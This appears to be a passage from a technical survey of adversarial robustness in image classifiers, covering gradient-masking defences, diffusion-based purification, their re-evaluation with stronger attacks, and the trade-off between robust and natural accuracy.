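BPDA restores the missing part of the gradient by treating the operator as smooth on the backward pass. The attack can then keep pushing a feature towards the edge of the band while the output stays the same. RobustBench lists results for both versions of APGD with BPDA. All values in the table are robust accuracies in percent at 8/255, and the base is the same network without MeanSparse.

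| Dataset and base network | Base, best known | MeanSparse, AutoAttack | MeanSparse, APGD with BPDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-94-16 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-10, RaWideResNet-70-16 | 71.07 | 72.08 | 68.94 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-70-16 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

MeanSparse appeared to add 1.0 to 2.1 points, but under the better attack it scored 0.4 to 2.1 points below the base network in every test. The base networks are probably more robust, since stronger attacks have hardly lowered the accuracy of plain adversarially trained networks. The sudden jumps that MeanSparse introduces may explain the loss, because the base network was adversarially trained without them and never learned to withstand them.

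Square, AutoAttack's gradient-free attack, is too weak to reveal an error of this size. In July 2026, Bunzel ranked models by AutoAttack accuracy and therefore still named MeanSparse the most robust on CIFAR-10. By best known accuracy, MeanSparse ranks second, behind the network it was meant to improve.

### Defences that compute in many steps

A defence from 2021 adds a neural ODE to a WideResNet-70-16. A neural ODE is a network component in which the features change over time according to a differential equation, in this case one designed to make small disturbances die out. The defence's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 71.28 percent under AutoAttack. RobustBench then tested it on adversarial examples that APGD had computed on the original WideResNet, and its accuracy fell to 64.20 percent, below the original network's 66.56 percent.

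*Interpretability-Guided Test-Time Adversarial Defense* (2024) found another sign of masking in this defence. RayS, an attack that does not use gradients, was stronger than AutoAttack.

The same problem appeared in 2025 in classifiers that fit a small neural network to an image and then classify that network's weights instead of the image's pixels. PGD, which has to compute gradients through the fitting process, had little success against them. *Adversarial Attacks in Weight-Space Classifiers* (2025) reports that BPDA lowered robust accuracy on handwritten digits to 9 percent at a budget of 32 levels. The paper still describes these classifiers as inherently robust to gradient-based white-box attacks, but this is weak evidence of robust accuracy because a white-box attacker can use BPDA. Defences that clean an image with a diffusion model before classifying it also run many steps and are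 similarly difficult to evaluate.

### Ensemble everything everywhere

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argue that people see an object through a stream of slightly different views, as their eyes move and refocus, while a classifier gets one fixed image. Their defence therefore makes four copies of each CIFAR image, at 32 × 32, 16 × 16, 8 × 8 and 4 × 4 pixels. It adds random noise, shifts and colour changes, enlarges the copies to the same size, and gives them all to the network at once.

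The second component uses the network's intermediate layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a simple classifier on the features of each layer and attacked the final output. When the attack made the network label a dog as a car, the classifiers on most earlier layers still labeled it a dog. An ensemble of these classifiers might therefore resist an attack that fools only those on the last few layers.

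Averaging the layers' logits would let one badly fooled layer outvote the others. Fort and Lakshminarayanan instead combine them with a rule called CrossMax:

1. Subtract each layer's highest logit from all of its logits, so that every layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. For each class, take the third-highest score among the layers, or the median when combining several similar networks.

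The table shows the effect for three predictors, using the median. The attack has fooled only predictor A.

| Logits | Cat (correct) | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor A | 2 | 20 | 0 |
| Predictor B | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Predictor C | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Average | 4.3 | 8.3 | 0.3 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −3 | −2 |

The average gives "dog", but CrossMax gives "cat". CrossMax also makes the gradient much less useful to the attacker, because the score for a class depends on whichever predictor is in the middle position. Once the attacker has shifted that predictor, another takes its place and the gradient changes abruptly.

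Without adversarial training, a ResNet-152 with the multi-resolution input alone scored 41.44 percent on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised classifiers. Adding the intermediate layers raised this to 53.12 percent, and combining three such networks raised it to 71.88 percent. Light adversarial training with a single-step attack brought the three-network combination to 78.13 percent. On CIFAR-100, the best results were 48.16 percent without adversarial training and 51.28 percent with it, both above the leaderboard's top score at the time, 42.67 percent.

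The 78.13 percent figure was uncertain even before anyone designed a better attack. It comes from 128 test images, of which the network classified 100 correctly. The standard error is about 3.7 points, so the leading network's 73.71 percent is well within the margin of error. The same results table gives 72.65 percent after the second of the two attacks. The 78.13 percent apparently comes from classifying the attacked images again, when new random noise can undo some of the successful attacks.

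There were also good reasons to take the defence seriously. Its natural accuracy was about 90 percent, and it had done well against an attack intended for randomised classifiers. The most persuasive evidence was the images produced when Fort and Lakshminarayanan let the attack make very large changes. It turned a pear into two apples and a cloud into a snowy mountain, and it produced recognisable objects from a plain grey image. Attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise, while attacks on adversarially trained networks were already known to produce more meaningful ones. The pictures therefore suggested that the gradients worked and that the network used the same features as people.

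*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2024) trained the defence with its official code and examined how its loss changes around an image. The loss surface was full of spikes. Fixing the random noise removed most of them, but CrossMax still left local peaks and dips that could trap a gradient attack.

They therefore computed adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averages the layers instead of using CrossMax, and tested them on the real defence. This goes further than BPDA, because the substitute replaces CrossMax on the forward pass as well. The table shows the percentage accuracy on 100 test images at 8/255 as they added each improvement.

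| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| PGD on the copy without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| The same, with EOT | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| The same, with more steps, more random draws and a different loss | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Replacing CrossMax lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 21 points, more than any other single change. Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had meanwhile developed a separate attack based on APGD, which lowered accuracy to 13.8 percent on CIFAR-10 and 15.9 percent on CIFAR-100. If an image counts as robust only when it withstands both attacks, the accuracies are 10.9 and 13.6 percent. These figures are imprecise because they come from only 100 images, but the drop from AutoAttack's results is far too large to be chance.

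The first version of the evaluation, from November 2024, had a bug in its attack. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's budget from the previous one's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could be ten times larger than the rules allowed. Fort found the bug, and the figures above come from the corrected version.

Zhang and colleagues tested single networks because Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released the larger combinations or the versions with adversarial training. Nobody has therefore measured whether the 78.13 percent figure would hold. It probably would not, because the unreleased versions use the same random inputs and CrossMax rule that caused AutoAttack to overstate robustness.

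The recognisable pictures were poor evidence of robustness. Some of the small changes that cause misclassification also look meaningful, such as one that turns a cat into a dog, while others do not. ME-Net, one of the 13 defences in the 2020 survey, had also combined interpretable changes with low robustness. Interpretable gradients are often found in robust networks but do not guarantee robustness.

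### Which figures have held

Zhang and colleagues regard adversarial training as the only unbroken defence among those without a mathematical proof. It can still fail if the attack used in training is weak, as happened with thermometer encoding and *k-Winners-Take-All*. But the highest surviving figures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet all come from adversarially trained networks without components that obstruct gradients.

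Habibi and colleagues reported 76.63 percent for their randomised oscillator network, averaging gradients over 20 random draws. Zhang and colleagues found that their attack on *Ensemble everything everywhere* kept improving up to about 100 draws. The oscillator network may need fewer, but the 76.63 percent is best treated as provisional.

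## Do defences that process the image at test time do better?

Some defences process each image before or during classification, usually with a diffusion model, instead of changing the classifier's weights as adversarial training does. Their developers have reported up to 93.04 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, but no outside evaluation with correct gradients has confirmed a figure above 80 percent. Most of those figures fell far below 80 percent under a better attack, and the few that remain come only from the developers. RobustBench's rules exclude these methods.

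### Diffusion purification

The best-known example is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*. It has three stages.

1. Fade the image slightly and add random noise: x(t*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · z. Here z is Gaussian noise, and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the diffusion time t* rises from 0 to 1.
2. Run the diffusion model backwards from t* to 0. Each step removes some of the noise and adds a little fresh randomness.
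3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

For CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues set t* to 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, this makes α about 0.90 and gives the noise a standard deviation of about 41 levels out of 255. That is five times the largest change an attacker can make to a pixel value, so the noise might hide the attack while leaving the object visible. If t* is too large, the noise erases the object as well.

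Nie and colleagues proved that attacked and unattacked images become statistically more alike as noise is added to both, but the proof does not establish how alike they are at t* = 0.1. They also proved a limit on how far the purified image can be from the original. That limit is never smaller than the attacker's change, so it does not guarantee that purification removes any of that change.

With a WideResNet-28-10 that had no adversarial training, DiffPure had a natural accuracy of 89.02 percent and a robust accuracy of 70.64 percent under AutoAttack on 512 test images. Under BPDA, which replaces the purifier's gradient with a simple approximation, its robust accuracy was 81.40 percent.

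Nie and colleagues also replaced the random denoising with an equivalent process that adds no fresh noise. Natural accuracy rose slightly to 90.79 percent, but robust accuracy fell to 39.86 percent. They suggest that randomness makes the defence stronger, but it could also have made their attack weaker, which is a reason to doubt the higher robust accuracy they measured with random denoising.

### Diffusion classifiers

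A diffusion model can also classify images by itself. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, use one that predicts the noise in an image given a class label. They add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise once for each class, and average the squared error over many noise levels. The class with the smallest error wins. If E_y is the average error for class y, its probability is

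p(y | x) = exp(−E_y) / Σₖ exp(−E_k)

If the errors are 10 for "cat", 12 for "dog" and much larger for the rest, "cat" gets a probability of about 88 percent.

This classifier had a robust accuracy of only 35.94 percent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Chen and colleagues therefore added a stage before classification that changes the image, in five steps and by at most 8/255, to make it more probable under the diffusion model. The combination, called the Robust Diffusion Classifier, had a robust accuracy of 75.67 percent on 512 test images, with a natural accuracy of 89.85 percent.

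That figure came from AutoAttack, with BPDA used to approximate gradients through the added stage. Exact gradients needed too much memory for the five-step defence but could be computed for a one-step version. On that version, accuracy was 69.53 percent under attack with exact gradients and 69.92 percent with BPDA, a difference of two images. Chen and colleagues concluded that BPDA was sufficient, but its error could grow over five steps. They also found that repeated gradient calculations pointed in almost the same direction, so randomness was not misleading the attack, though that direction could still be wrong.

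Even if no better attack lowers it, the 75.67 percent figure is not clearly a record. It was measured on 512 images, which gives a standard error of about 1.9 points, so it is hard to distinguish from the 73.71 percent of the best network on RobustBench.

Chen and colleagues also calculated that an ideal diffusion classifier would have 100 percent robust accuracy. But their ideal model fits the test images and their labels perfectly, so it can match an attacked image to the stored original. The result is little evidence of robustness on images the model has never seen.

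### Why these defences are hard to attack

*DiffAttack* (2023) names three obstacles to gradient-based attacks on diffusion purifiers: gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, the memory needed to compute them, and randomness. An ordinary backward pass uses a lot of memory because it needs the intermediate results of every denoising step. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, tested a related purifier that takes 1,500 steps and found that this method ran out of GPU memory beyond 150 steps.

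Researchers have used several ways around this:

- **BPDA** usually assumes that the purifier returns its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that this works fairly well for blurring and JPEG compression, but diffusion purifiers alter even unattacked images too much.
- **The adjoint method**, which Nie and colleagues used, gets the gradient by solving a second differential equation. It needs little memory, but numerical errors can distort the result.
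- **A surrogate process** computes the gradient through fewer, larger denoising steps. Lee and Kim (2023) proposed it in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*.
- **Checkpointing** stores only the image after each step and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. The gradient is exact, and the attack takes about twice as long.

Small errors in the gradient can greatly weaken an attack. If a linear classifier's weights all have the same size, an attacker who gets 60 percent of the gradient signs right moves 60 percent of the pixel values in the harmful direction and 40 percent in the helpful one. The score then shifts by only 20 percent of the worst case, so many images that the attacker could have broken count as robust.

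### What better gradients revealed

Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure with 200 steps of PGD, averaging each gradient over 20 random purifications. Robust accuracy was 74.38 percent with adjoint gradients and 46.84 percent with surrogate gradients. Accuracy fell even further in their attack on GDMP, a purifier that uses the input image to guide denoising. The table lists these accuracies and those from later re-evaluations, in percent. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

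| Re-evaluation | Defence | Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 74.38 | 46.84 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | GDMP, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 75.59 | 24.06 |
| Chen and colleagues, 2023 | DiffPure with a larger classifier, CIFAR-10 | 512 | 71.29 | 44.53 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | DiffPure, CIFAR-10 | 510 | 70.64 | 41.76 |
| Du and colleagues, 2026 | Energy-based purifier, CIFAR-10 | 510 | 54.90 | 6.08 |
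| Du and colleagues, 2026 | DiffPure with a ResNet-50, ImageNet | 100 | 40.93 | 22.00 |

Chen and colleagues and Du and colleagues used exact gradients. Du and colleagues also ran BPDA on the same 510 images, and DiffPure's accuracy was 86.08 percent, more than twice its accuracy under exact gradients. They also trained a new version of the energy-based purifier, which makes an image look more natural through many small random steps, with smoother activations. This version's accuracy was 49.80 percent under BPDA, so the better gradients account for about 44 points of the fall.

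The later CIFAR-10 results for DiffPure are all close to the 39.86 percent that Nie and colleagues had measured without random denoising. Most of DiffPure's apparent advantage therefore came from an attack that worked poorly against the random version.

DiffPure's long denoising chain adds little robustness. *ADBM* (2024) attacked DiffPure with a faster sampler and found robust accuracy of 41.21 percent with 100 denoising steps and 41.41 percent with one.

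AutoAttack is also a poor test for these defences. Lee and Kim found that DiffPure's accuracy was 63.60 percent under AutoAttack, nearly 17 points higher than under PGD with the same kind of gradient. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) therefore tests its purification method using PGD with 200 steps, 20 random draws and exact gradients. But *PurSAMERE* (2026) still gives a headline robust accuracy of 69.08 percent under BPDA, which is weak evidence unless exact gradients give a similar result.

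### How to score a random classifier

A classifier with a random purifier may label the same attacked image correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next. Suppose it mislabels an image on 20 percent of runs. If the evaluator runs it once, the image has an 80 percent chance of counting as robust. If the attacker can submit the image ten times and needs only one error, that chance falls to 11 percent. If the defence takes a majority vote over many runs, it almost always labels the image correctly.

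Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, argue that a single run understates the risk from repeated submissions. They also warn that averaging gradients over all purifications can weaken an attack, so they concentrate on the purifications that are easiest to break. Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, found errors in earlier checkpointing code, such as rounding that, in some implementations, could make the backward pass use slightly different time steps from the forward pass. With corrected gradients and several purifications of each attacked image, robust accuracy fell below 17.19 percent.

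That figure is consistent with the 41.76 percent that Du and colleagues measured. They averaged the predictions from 50 purifications, which removed most of the benefit of resubmitting an image. With a single purification, they measured 43.53 percent.

Kassis and colleagues also reduced accuracy to almost zero, even against a majority vote, by making smooth changes across neighbouring pixels. Those changes do not follow the usual ℓ∞ budget, so the result is not comparable with the benchmark figures.

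Randomness can also make an attack look stronger than it is. *DiffAttack* reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88 percent. When Du and colleagues ran its code and classified each attacked image 50 times, they measured 61.57 percent. An evaluation that counts an attack as successful after the first wrong answer includes images that were misclassified only by chance.

### Are randomness and cost real protection?

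Defenders can reply that an attacker cannot predict the random noise and may not have enough computing power. The first point is consistent with the white-box definition, which gives the attacker the weights and the defence but not the outcome of future random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) gave the attacker those draws and found that the purifiers could hardly remove adversarial changes. This attacker is stronger than the standard one, so the experiment does not measure ordinary white-box accuracy, but it suggests that purification works mainly by making the attacker's target unpredictable.

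The re-evaluations in the table averaged over their own random purifications, so they did not require the defence's draws. The resulting accuracies already include whatever protection the randomness provided.

Attacking a purifier takes a lot of computation. An attack with 100 steps and 20 draws per step, on a purifier with 100 denoising steps, runs 200,000 denoising steps for each image and computes gradients through all of them. In *Keep It Real* (2025), a successful attack on a diffusion purifier took two days on two A100 GPUs. This may deter some real attackers, but the white-box definition sets no limit on computation.

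The defender also needs extra computation for every image. Nie and colleagues consider DiffPure too slow for real-time use. A basic diffusion classifier needs one network call for each class at each noise level, or 10,000 calls for ten classes and 1,000 levels. Chen and colleagues modified the network to handle all classes in one call at each noise level, which reduces the total to 1,000. Huang and colleagues note that the computation such classifiers need generally grows with the number of classes, which makes a full evaluation on ImageNet impractical.

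### Frozen features and tensor networks

Using the diffusion model's internal features without generating an image takes less computation. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) keeps the diffusion model's weights fixed and trains only a small classifier on top. With a single linear layer as the classifier, the model reached 61.9 percent accuracy on unmodified ImageNet images and 46.3 percent under a ten-step PGD attack.

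Huang and colleagues found that robust accuracy drops substantially when the attack averages its gradients over the random noise. When they fixed the noise, the features resisted small changes better than those of an ordinary classifier but less well than those of an adversarially trained network.

Purification is also possible without a trained generative model. In *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation*, Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) shrink the image by averaging neighbouring pixels and approximate the result with a tensor network, a product of many small arrays. They then rebuild the image at increasing resolutions, keeping each version close to the coarser one before it. Averaging weakens scattered adversarial changes and makes them more like Gaussian noise, which tensor networks remove well.

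Lin and colleagues argue that their method is harder to attack because it has no fixed parameters, but a white-box attacker knows the algorithm and can run it, so nothing is hidden. The attacker can also shift neighbouring pixels in the same direction, a change that averaging does not weaken. Lin and colleagues report a gain of 26.45 points over adversarial training, averaged over several types of attack. Most adversarially trained networks are trained against only one type, so this average is weak evidence about performance on the ℓ∞ benchmark.

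### The figures above 80 percent

The highest reported robust accuracies come from defences that optimise the image at test time. CLIPure, for example, adjusts the image in steps using CLIP, a network that matches images with text. Its two versions had reported accuracies of 91.1 and 88.0 percent. In *TARO*, Wesego and Rooshenas (2026) corrected the gradients, and both accuracies fell to 0.0 percent.

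The error was easy to make. Each step of such a defence moves the image z against the gradient of some loss L:

z_new = z − η · L′(z)

For a single pixel value, the derivative of this step is 1 − η · L″(z). By default, PyTorch treats L′ as a constant, which drops the second term and gives a derivative of 1. If η · L″(z) is 1.5, the correct derivative is −0.5, so the attack moves the pixel the wrong way. Averaging over random draws cannot correct this, because the same term is missing from every draw.

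The table lists some of the CIFAR-10 figures above 80 percent at 8/255, each with the result of another attack on the same defence. All the values except those for DiffPure come from Wesego and Rooshenas, who developed the last three defences. Score-Opt-N is an older defence that also optimises the image.

| Defence | Robust accuracy (%) | Attack | Other attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPure-Cos | 91.1 | AutoAttack with incomplete gradients | 0.0 |
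| CLIPure-Diff | 88.0 | AutoAttack with incomplete gradients | 0.0 |
| Score-Opt-N | 90.07 | BPDA | 65.62 |
| DiffPure | 81.40 | BPDA | 41.76 |
| TARO-2 | 88.27 | 20-step PGD with approximate gradients | 71.09 |
| TARO-2-AA | 86.91 | 20-step PGD with approximate gradients | 87.50 |
| AAOpt | 85.12 | 20-step PGD with approximate gradients | 85.54 |

At each step, TARO-2 denoises the image twice, after adding a little noise and after adding more, and moves the image towards a combination of the two results. The result from the noisier version should contain less of the attack, while the other preserves more detail. AAOpt instead uses a second model that has learned what adversarial changes look like, and TARO-2-AA combines the two methods. TARO-3-AA, which uses three noise levels, has the highest reported figure, 93.04 percent under BPDA, but it scored 87.46 percent under 20-step PGD with approximate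 gradients. On an A100 GPU, five steps of TARO-2 take 1.38 seconds for 128 images. With the 20 steps and 20 random draws used in the main tests, it would take nearly a second per image.

For the last three rows, the other attack was AutoAttack with gradients through the whole optimisation, run on 128 images. It lowered TARO-2's accuracy by 17 points but left TARO-2-AA and AAOpt above 80 percent. The sample is small, but a result of 87.50 percent would be unlikely if the true accuracy were below 80 percent.

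A weak attack is a more likely explanation. Lee and Kim had already found AutoAttack much less effective than PGD against diffusion purifiers. That may also be true here, because Score-Opt-O, which is closely related to Score-Opt-N, scored 74.22 percent under the full AutoAttack test but only 64.96 percent under PGD. Wesego and Rooshenas did not report results for a long PGD attack with exact gradients on TARO-2-AA or AAOpt.

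TARO-2-AA also used a different learning rate and noise schedule against PGD than against BPDA. A white-box attacker chooses the attack after the defender has fixed the defence, so a valid robust accuracy must come from one configuration tested against every attack. The 87.50 percent is therefore an upper bound from one small test and is not yet evidence that a classifier has passed 80 percent.

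## Must a classifier give up natural accuracy to be robust?

Robust classifiers make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary ones do. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has a natural accuracy of 93.68 percent, while the best ordinary classifier reaches 99.50 percent. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that some loss is unavoidable for certain kinds of data. Photographs are probably not that kind of data, but no robust classifier has yet matched the natural accuracy of the best ordinary ones. This loss accounts for only a small part of the gap between robust accuracy and 100 percent.

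### A case where the conflict is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues' proof uses an artificial task with two equally common classes, +1 and −1. Each example has one reliable feature, which equals the correct label 95 percent of the time and the opposite label otherwise. It also has many weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of +η for one class and −η for the other, where η is small.

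Suppose there are 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03. A single weak feature has the correct sign 51.2 percent of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign is correct 99.87 percent of the time. A classifier trained only for natural accuracy will therefore rely on the weak features.

An ℓ∞ attacker with a budget of 2η = 0.06 can shift every weak feature towards the wrong class. This moves their mean from +0.03 to −0.03, and the sign of the average is then correct only 0.13 percent of the time. The reliable feature is either +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only this feature is right 95 percent of the time, with or without this attack.

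No classifier can have both advantages. If the reliable feature is right with probability p and the natural accuracy is at least 1 − δ, then

robust accuracy ≤ δ · p / (1 − p)

If p = 0.95 and natural accuracy is 99 percent, robust accuracy can be at most 0.01 × 19, or 19 percent. The limit rises to 76 percent at 96 percent natural accuracy, and to 95 percent at 95 percent natural accuracy. The classifier that uses only the reliable feature reaches the 95 percent limit.

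The limit comes from examples whose features conflict. Among 100 unaltered examples, the reliable feature indicates the wrong class in about 5, while the weak features indicate the right one. A classifier with 99 percent natural accuracy makes only one error in 100, so it can follow the reliable feature in at most one of those 5. An attack reverses the weak features, so they conflict with the reliable feature in the 95 examples where it is right. The classifier cannot distinguish these conflicts from the natural ones, so it again follows the reliable feature at most one time in five and gets at most 19 of the 95 right. In the other 5 examples, both the reliable and the weak features indicate the wrong class.

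The conflict between accuracy and robustness depends on the assumption that an allowed change can make an example of one class look just like a natural example of the other. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that they implicitly assume no classifier can be both very accurate and robust on this task. More training data would not help, because the limit applies even when the distribution is known exactly. The conflict would disappear if the reliable feature always matched the label, and nearly disappear if the budget were much smaller than η.

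A linear classifier for handwritten 5s and 7s showed a similar pattern in real images. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that were only weakly related to the label, while adversarial training did not. Adding pixels with weaker links to the label to an ordinary classifier raised its natural accuracy and lowered its robustness. Deep networks can combine pixels in more complicated ways, so this result may not carry over to them.

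### Do real image classes overlap?

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured how close images of different classes are to each other. On CIFAR-10, the closest two training images from different classes are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ distance, or about 54 levels out of 255. The smallest distance between a test image and a training image of another class is 0.220, or about 56 levels. An attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8 levels, so moving two images towards each other would close at most 16 levels of the gap. Classes were also well separated in datasets of handwritten digits and house numbers, and in a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes, apart from a handful of duplicate or very noisy images.

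Yang and colleagues proved that if classes are separated in this way, there is a classifier that is both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. It gives each image the label of the class that contains the nearest image. With a separation of 54 levels, an attacked cat picture is at most 8 levels from the original and at least 46 from any picture of another class, so the label is still "cat". The same separation works for budgets up to 27 levels.

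The proof does not give a way to learn such a classifier, because the rule needs every image that could occur in each class. If only the training images are available, the rule becomes nearest-neighbour classification, which gets only about 35 percent of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images right (Bai, Anderson and colleagues, 2023, *Improving the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off of Classifiers via Adaptive Smoothing*).

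The measured distances also cannot rule out the kind of conflict that Tsipras and colleagues described. Two images are far apart in ℓ∞ if they differ greatly in just one of their 3,072 values, a condition that is easily met. Among 60,000 examples from the artificial task with 10,000 weak features each, even the closest pair from opposite classes would typically differ by more than 4 in some feature. The theorem still applies to this task, even though that difference is over 30 times the distance that two attacks of size 0.06 could close.

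Yang and colleagues accept that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy over the whole distribution of images unless the available images represent it well. Human vision is better evidence that accuracy and robustness are compatible, since people still recognise most photographs after changes this small. But Tsipras and colleagues note that people are less accurate than the best models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. Robustness might therefore still require giving up the last few points of natural accuracy.

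Current networks lose more than that, and much of the loss seems to come from poor generalisation. Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had 99.84 percent natural accuracy and about 93.5 percent accuracy under ten-step PGD on its training images, but 83.51 and 43.51 percent on test images. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised a TRADES network's natural accuracy from 84.46 to 84.69 percent and its robust accuracy from 48.58 to 52.32 percent. The network without dropout had therefore not reached a point where improving one kind of accuracy required losing some of the other. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) likewise argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise.

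### How much natural accuracy do robust models lose?

Bunzel compared the natural accuracy of 186 robust models from RobustBench with that of ordinary classifiers. The table gives the mean natural accuracy of the robust models in percent and their mean shortfall in points. A "matched" network has the same architecture as the robust model or a similar one. The last column includes only models with an exact match.

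| Benchmark | Robust models | Natural accuracy | Shortfall from best ordinary model | From matched network | From exact match (models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 98 | 87.49 | 12.01 | 7.59 | 7.92 (41) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 91.79 | 7.71 | 3.50 | 4.04 (9) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 38 | 66.61 | 29.47 | 17.47 | 13.96 (10) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 30 | 73.12 | 17.88 | 8.52 | 8.52 (30) |

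The matched comparison is fairer because the best ordinary models often have newer architectures. But many architectures popular in robustness research have no published accuracy after ordinary training, so Bunzel used the accuracy of a related network as a proxy for 94 of the 184 models with a match. For instance, the proxy for the WideResNet-70-16 is the natural accuracy of the smaller WideResNet-40-8, which is 95.34 percent on CIFAR-10.

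On CIFAR-100, the proxies appear to contain an error. Bunzel lists a WideResNet-70-16 with 75.13 percent natural accuracy as 20.21 points below its proxy, which implies a proxy accuracy of 95.34 percent. This is exactly the CIFAR-10 figure for the WideResNet-40-8, while an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 is listed at only 80.75 percent on CIFAR-100. The mean shortfall of 17.47 points is therefore probably too large. The shortfall of 13.96 points from exact matches is more reliable, although it covers only ten models.

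Even when a robust network is compared with an ordinary one of the same architecture, the measured loss in natural accuracy depends on how the ordinary network was trained. Bunzel uses 96.0 percent for an ordinary WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, while RobustBench lists one at 94.78 percent. The most robust WideResNet-28-10 on the leaderboard has 92.16 percent, which is 3.8 points below Bunzel's figure and 2.6 below RobustBench's. Training data can also differ, since many robust networks were trained on generated images that were not used for the ordinary ones. The loss is therefore not due to adversarial training alone.

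The averages also include many old and weak models. The ten CIFAR-10 models with the highest AutoAttack accuracy in ℓ∞ have a mean natural accuracy of 93.65 percent, 5.85 points below the best ordinary classifier. The corresponding shortfall is 13.06 points for ImageNet and 21.21 points for CIFAR-100. The mean natural accuracy of new robust ImageNet models rose from 62.56 percent in 2019 to 77.35 percent in 2024. The best ordinary model improved by only 3.5 points over the same period, so the shortfall fell from 25.0 to 13.7 points.

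### Combining a robust and an ordinary network

One way to recover natural accuracy is to use two networks. Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *MixedNUTS*, take a weighted average of the probabilities from an ordinary network and a robust one:

mixed probability = (1 − α) · ordinary + α · robust

The mixture gives the robust network a weight α of at least 0.5 and the ordinary network a weight of 1 − α. In the worst case, an attacker makes the ordinary network give a wrong class a probability of 1, which adds 1 − α to that class's probability in the mixture. The mixture is still correct if the robust network gives the right class a probability more than (1 − α)/α higher than that of any other class. With α = 0.6, the required lead is about 0.67.

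The table uses α = 0.6 for two imaginary cat pictures. On the attacked picture, the robust network outweighs the ordinary one. On the unaltered picture, the robust network is wrong but unsure, and the ordinary network corrects it.

| Picture and class | Ordinary network | Robust network | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked, cat | 0.00 | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Attacked, dog | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Unaltered, cat | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
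| Unaltered, dog | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

This requires a robust network that is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. In the adaptive smoothing experiments, Bai and colleagues measured the gap between the two highest class probabilities that a robust ResNet-18 gave each image. The gap averaged 0.774 on attacked images that the network classified correctly and 0.434 on unaltered images that it misclassified.

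MixedNUTS widens this difference by applying a formula to the robust network's logits that shrinks small margins between classes and enlarges large ones. Once the attacked images are available, a search over 512 combinations can set the formula's three constants in seconds. The ordinary network contributes only its top class, with a probability of 1. Neither network needs further training.

Adaptive smoothing instead adds a third network, which takes internal features of the other two as input and sets α for each image. This third network should give more weight to the ordinary network when an image looks unaltered and to the robust one when it looks attacked. An attacker can try to fool the third network too, so Bai and colleagues trained it on attacks that were also designed to lower α.

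The next table gives natural and then robust accuracy in percent. The ordinary networks have no robust accuracy.

| Method and dataset | Robust network alone | Ordinary network, natural | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-10 | 93.27 / 71.07 | 98.50 | 95.19 / 69.71 |
| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-10 | 93.25 / 70.69 | 98.50 | 95.23 / 68.06 |
| MixedNUTS, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 91.38 | 83.08 / 41.80 |
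| Adaptive smoothing, CIFAR-100 | 75.22 / 42.67 | 91.38 | 85.21 / 38.72 |
| MixedNUTS, ImageNet | 78.92 / 59.56 | 86.18 | 81.48 / 58.50 |

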